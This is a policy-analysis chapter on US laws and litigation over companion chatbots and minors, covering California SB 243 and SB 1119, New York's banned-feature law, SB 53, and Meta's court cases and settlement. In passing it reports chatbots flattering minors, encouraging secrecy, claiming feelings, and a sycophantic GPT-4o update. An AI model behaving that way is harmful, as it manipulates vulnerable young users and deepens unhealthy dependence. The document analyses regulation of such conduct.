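
### California's first chatbot law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images.

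These duties apply whether or not anyone has complained or sued, so a start-up needs a crisis protocol on the day it releases its first companion chatbot.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. But the law doesn't require them to report how many users needed a referral. Two companies could each report 100,000 referrals even if one had missed 10,000 users who expressed suicidal thoughts and the other had missed 400,000.

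Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum helps people whose losses are hard to value. If each missed referral counted as a separate violation, a user with 50 missed referrals could claim $50,000. The user would still have to show an injury and link it to the violations, without an audit as evidence.

New York already had a similar law. WSHU (2025) reported that it requires crisis referrals and reminders every three hours, and that fines the attorney general collects go to suicide prevention.

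On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have banned offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or hold sexually explicit conversations with them. Few companies could have been confident of meeting that standard, and Newsom feared that the bill would keep minors off chatbots altogether. Legislators had already narrowed it in response to opponents. Gizmodo, citing SFGate, reported that technology companies had lobbied heavily for the veto. Sixteen days after the veto, under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and senators, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.

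### Adam's Law

Newsom signed a much broader law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its sponsors named it after Adam Raine, and his parents thanked them in a statement the California State Senate released. OpenAI also supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), moves the main duty to before launch. From July 2027, a company that lets minors use a companion chatbot must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified version. The assessment must cover several kinds of harm, including severe psychological harm. The company chooses most of the tests, but it must explain its methods and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. Fear of lawsuits can make a company avoid research into a popular feature, but this law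 prohibits launching without that research.

If the law had applied in April 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to assess its flattering update to GPT-4o before launching it. The company could have argued that a change of tone was not a "substantial modification", which the law defines as an update that materially changes functionality or performance. But the law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards minors, including excessive praise, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, and encouraging a child to hide their use of the chatbot.

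The law also sets limits that only a parent can change. By default, a minor can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the company must turn off push notifications and, in most cases, memory of past conversations. These limits also protect teenagers whose parents never link an account to use parental controls. They depend on the company knowing which users are minors.

If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a minor will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A company can comply with this part of the law without alerting parents, although Lecher wrote that companies will have to alert them. OpenAI used almost the same words for the threshold in its old policy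 on calling the police, which it later loosened. The duty covers only danger to the child, so it would not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge account.

When a company knows that a minor has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Megan Garcia had testified that she could not read her son's last messages. The new record-keeping duty would stop a company from deleting such messages, but it would not by itself entitle a parent to see them.

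Companies that already offer chatbots to minors must have their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the main duties begin, and another every two years. They also need an audit before any substantial change that, by their own assessment, would increase the risk to children. Auditors can see the necessary internal documents, but the public gets only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a fuller summary and can demand the report itself for cause, but must keep it confidential. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could exclude many specialised companion services.

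Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. In the earlier cost model, a company with a 10 percent chance of detection would keep waiting unless the penalty exceeded $15 million a month. A negligent violation could reach that amount if it affected 3,000 children a month, a small number for a service as large as ChatGPT. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but if the harm is emotional, they must show serious emotional distress. SB 243's $1,000 minimum does not apply to these claims.

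The switch from SB 243 to SB 1119 seems to leave a gap. SB 1119 removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminders, and sets no later date for the removal, so those duties probably end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin. The crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

### New York's banned features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October 2026 that bans 12 "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, starting on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, imply that it has a personal relationship with the minor, present opinions as its own, flatter the minor, or encourage the minor to keep secrets. The law also bans sexually explicit replies and replies that promote self-harm.

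The law covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools limited to subjects such as customer service, so OpenAI can't avoid it by calling ChatGPT a general assistant. A company also can't use its user contract to limit its liability under the law, as Character.AI tried to do in the Texas case.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order companies to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The penalty might also include shutting down the chatbot, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But the law does not establish audits or a private right to sue, so enforcement depends on complaints to the attorney general and on how much testing that office does.

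The wording gives the office wide discretion. If 100,000 minors each received one flattering reply, such as praise for an essay, and each reply counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. No court is likely to impose that much for such replies. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

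One prohibition could weaken a safeguard. New York bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. That would stop a companion chatbot from exploiting something a minor confided earlier. But in May 2026 OpenAI began using short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations to recognise dangerous requests, and New York's ban, unlike California's restriction on memory, has no exception for safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations that might resolve the conflict, but a cautious company may switch such notes off for minors in the meantime.

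James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the New York law the strongest of its kind in the country. His organisation is not neutral, since it helped develop the bill with the attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

It is too early to say how well either state will enforce its new law. The attorneys general in the eight state suits against OpenAI relied on older consumer protection laws.

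### Frontier AI laws, whistleblowers and insurance

California's SB 53, which LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates to 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, so these frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

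Under the law, a company still writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic could therefore drop a general promise to hold back, as it did in February 2026, but it could not quietly ignore one still in its framework without risking a penalty.

SB 53 also does little for people in crisis. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A series of suicides after separate conversations would not meet that definition, and neither would the Tumbler Ridge shooting. New York's law on advanced AI, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on large dangers. It requires safety plans and reports of threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

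SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It would not cover a researcher worried about teenagers becoming attached to a chatbot. But California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, so SB 1119 may have protected more of them indirectly. An employee's complaint about a flattering chatbot was product criticism in 2025, but from July 2027 the same complaint could be a report of a legal violation.

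Insiders have helped the states build cases. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later tested Instagram's safety tools, testified against the company in August 2026, the week before it settled with most of the states. His testimony alone cannot explain the settlement, because Meta also faced other evidence and a possible jury verdict.

Insurers could also check chatbot safeguards. One that expected to pay for lawsuits might charge a company less if clinicians had tested its chatbot, or refuse to cover it if they hadn't. There is no good public evidence that this has changed any chatbot's safeguards, and insurance can also make a company less likely to add them. The safeguard in the earlier example cost $2 million a month and saved the company $5 million. If an insurer would pay $90 million of the $100 million loss and ignored the safeguard when setting the premium, the saving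 would fall to $500,000, less than the safeguard's cost, and the company would wait. The risk of punitive damages would still give it some reason to act, because California does not let insurers cover them.

### What the New Mexico court would not order

A court can impose duties on a company that has refused them, but usually only after years of litigation. New Mexico's suit against Meta took more than two years to reach a verdict, in March 2026, when a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury. It concerned public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community as a whole. On 6 August he found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among teenagers and had facilitated child sexual exploitation. He ordered remedies including a $567 million fund to reduce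 the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

The state had also asked Biedscheid to make Meta remove infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the end of a feed, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. He refused. He reasoned that the whole industry used these features and that an order against Meta alone could unreasonably harm its ability to compete, so legislators or regulators should act instead. He also thought an order might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from many claims over content their users post.

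His first reason reflects the competition problem that discourages companies from acting alone, because a judge can bind only the company in court. The same problem could arise if a family asked a court to make one chatbot company end emotional conversations with teenagers. The free speech problem might be worse for chatbots, because an order about what a chatbot tells a user is closer to regulating speech than an order about how a feed scrolls. An order to verify ages, link accounts to parents or submit to audits would be easier to defend.

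### A settlement that depends on rivals

Twenty days after the New Mexico decision, during a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had accused it of encouraging children to use Facebook and Instagram excessively, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied wrongdoing. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

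The parties put the terms in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) noted that this turned Meta's limits for teenagers from company policy into legal obligations. A court can punish violations as contempt. PPC Land reported that the court entered the judgment on 26 August, so the deadlines run from 27 August.

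Some of the terms become stricter if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent ones.

| Term | Now | If the rivals are bound |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Meta's payments to the states | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

According to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the rivals can meet the condition by reaching similar settlements, becoming subject to laws with equivalent requirements, or complying voluntarily and having their compliance verified. They must also take on comparable payments. The condition can fail again if a new, similar app has at least five million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row.

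Conditional terms like these let a company accept a stricter limit without fearing that its users will move to a competitor. They also carry less antitrust risk than a private agreement, because the companies negotiate with the states instead of with each other. But they give the rivals little reason to join. A company that stays out avoids the payments and the limits, and may gain teenagers who have used up their two hours on Instagram.

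A single holdout can also block the stricter terms. If each of the three rivals had a 70 percent chance of accepting and decided independently, the chance that all three would accept would be 34 percent. In practice, their decisions would affect one another, and a law could bind all three at once. Effective pressure has to come from legislatures and the states' threat to sue. In OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised to pursue the entire industry.

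Meta wants its rivals to join, even though that would cost it about $5 billion more. On the day of the settlement, it published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures. Swift and Dinzeo (2026) observed in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* that the arrangement could benefit Meta by bringing its competitors under the same rules while leaving most of its recommendation business intact. Teenagers could also benefit, since a limit on one app protects them less if they can move to another.

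The settlement's requirements are more specific than most promises companies make about chatbots. Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy. An auditor approved by both sides will have access to raw data, staff and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it.

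The auditor's other recommendations don't bind Meta, and the states must keep the audit reports confidential. Béjar argued that the settlement should require independently measured reductions in harm. A company can answer a report about a harmful post within six hours and still leave the post online. Meetali Jain, who represents several families suing chatbot companies, objected that the settlement relies too heavily on parents and not enough on changing the design.

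New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the settlement did not go as far as what his state had already won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Neither the settlement nor New Mexico's win removes infinite scroll. New Mexico's penalties and fund come to about $440 per resident, while the other states will receive at most about $60 per resident over ten years. But New Mexico had to win two phases of a trial first, and the states that settled could have lost their trials.

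The California Attorney General's Office lists no duties about chatbots among the main terms of the states' settlement with Meta, so a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram could switch to a chatbot. The same structure could still work for the suits against OpenAI. For example, OpenAI might accept a one-hour limit on emotional conversations with minors if Google, Meta and Character.AI were bound by it too. The states settled with Meta nearly three years after filing their complaint. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had.

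### Laws that also came after the harm

Most of these rules are themselves reactions. California named a law after a teenager who had died. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul shared a letter at the New York signing from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Legislatures can also be slower than companies. OpenAI launched parental controls about five months after Adam Raine's death. California's main duties will begin more than two years after his death, and the first audits may come more than a year after those duties begin.

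Once a scandal has led to a law, the law also applies to companies that have had no scandal, including future ones, and to products released after public attention has faded. The delay before the first audits is still a drawback, and California could shorten it. Legislators presumably allowed time for an auditing profession to develop, since few firms yet know how to audit a chatbot's treatment of children.

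Laws drafted after a death may also focus on that kind of death. SB 243 dealt mainly with suicide, and California's rules did not cover eating disorders until SB 1119. Neither bill does much for adults with delusions, who appear often in the reports about ChatGPT but have received less attention from legislators than teenagers have.

### Companies that help write the rules

A company that can't prevent a law may try to shape it. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. A phrase in a definition can be enough to create an exemption. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship, so companies could dispute whether it covers a homework assistant that a lonely student treats as a friend. New York's definition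 is wider and leaves much less room for that dispute.

The history of SB 1119 suggests that industry pressure can change a bill. In an April 2026 letter, a coalition led by CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, objected that there were too few qualified auditors, that audits could expose business secrets, and that the attorney general could share the audits with outside researchers. The coalition also argued that third-party audits generally do not improve safety. The final law kept the audits but made the reports confidential, and it has no provision for sharing them with researchers. Researchers will therefore have less evidence to test the coalition's claim about safety. Other people may have asked for the same changes, so the coalition may not have been responsible for them.

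SB 1119 could give OpenAI an advantage over competitors. The company already offered parental controls, crisis referrals and alerts, so some of the requirements would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. But the law also limits teenagers' time on chatbots and exposes OpenAI to audits and lawsuits, so this advantage is unlikely to be the only reason the company supports it. Legislators also need information that companies have, such as how often a classifier is wrong. Companies' help is less worrying when the drafts and requested exemptions are public and people without a stake in the product can comment on them.

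### Rules that age, and the price of age checks

Chatbots change faster than statutes. California removed SB 243's three-hour reminders less than a year after enacting them, and New York's ban on old health information is already hard to reconcile with a newer safety technique. If future chatbots communicate mainly through video or act on a teenager's behalf, rules written for text conversations could miss the main danger.

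Legislators can write rules that adapt as chatbots change. New York lets its attorney general extend the list of banned features, without a new statute, to others that simulate companionship or deceive minors. California requires a risk assessment for each new version of a chatbot, and companies have to mention the public tests and research they used to design their evaluations. Both approaches are easier to update than a fixed list, but they give more influence to the attorney general in New York and to the companies in California.

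Age checks are harder to make harmless. Suppose a chatbot has one million users under 18 and nine million adult users, and its system correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would restrict 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and leave 100,000 minors with the adult version. A third of the restricted users would be adults, many of whom would have to provide a selfie or identity document to get the full product back.

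Both states try to limit the loss of privacy from age checks. In California, a company can use age information from a phone's operating system or app store, or skip the checks and apply most of the protections to everyone. New York requires companies to offer a choice of methods, including at least one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It also requires them to delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These rules reduce the amount of data that could leak, but an adult who wants to discuss depression in private may still be unwilling to prove their age first.

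Restrictions can also cut young people off from help. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the social media law Newsom signed alongside SB 1119 would deny teenagers essential information. SB 1119 allows chatbots to give children information about abuse and neglect, but a company worried about penalties may find it simpler to keep children out.

### A general duty of care or a detailed list

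A general duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without specifying each step. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for what is reasonable. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Hand's test resembles the earlier model of a company's decision, but it counts the injury to users instead of the company's expected loss. Under the test, the company in that model should adopt the $2 million safeguard because it would prevent $25 million of injuries, even though waiting is cheaper for the company. A general duty also covers dangers that nobody has listed, so it could have applied to flattery in April 2025, before most legislators had heard of the problem.

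Such a duty is hard to enforce because someone has to show what the company should have foreseen and what a reasonable competitor would have done, and experts may argue about that for years. A time limit is easier to check, since a tester can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot lets a 13-year-old keep talking after an hour. Suppose each violation carries a $5 million penalty, but the state would detect 60 percent of violations of the time limit and only 10 percent of failures to take reasonable care. The expected penalty would be $3 million for violating the time limit and $500,000 for failing to take reasonable care. Only the first exceeds the $1.5 million that the company in the earlier example would save by waiting.

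Companies may do only what a detailed list requires, as some makers of facial analysis software seem to have done after the public audits. A chatbot company could enforce every time limit while its chatbot still made teenagers more dependent during the hour they were allowed.

SB 1119 combines the two approaches. Its time limits and crisis duties are specific, but it also requires companies to assess the risk of other foreseeable harms and take reasonable measures against them. Children can sue only over the more specific duties. If a company's assessment overlooks an obvious danger, enforcement is up to public prosecutors. They will have no audits to consult for the first 18 months, and after that they will need a reason to demand the full reports.
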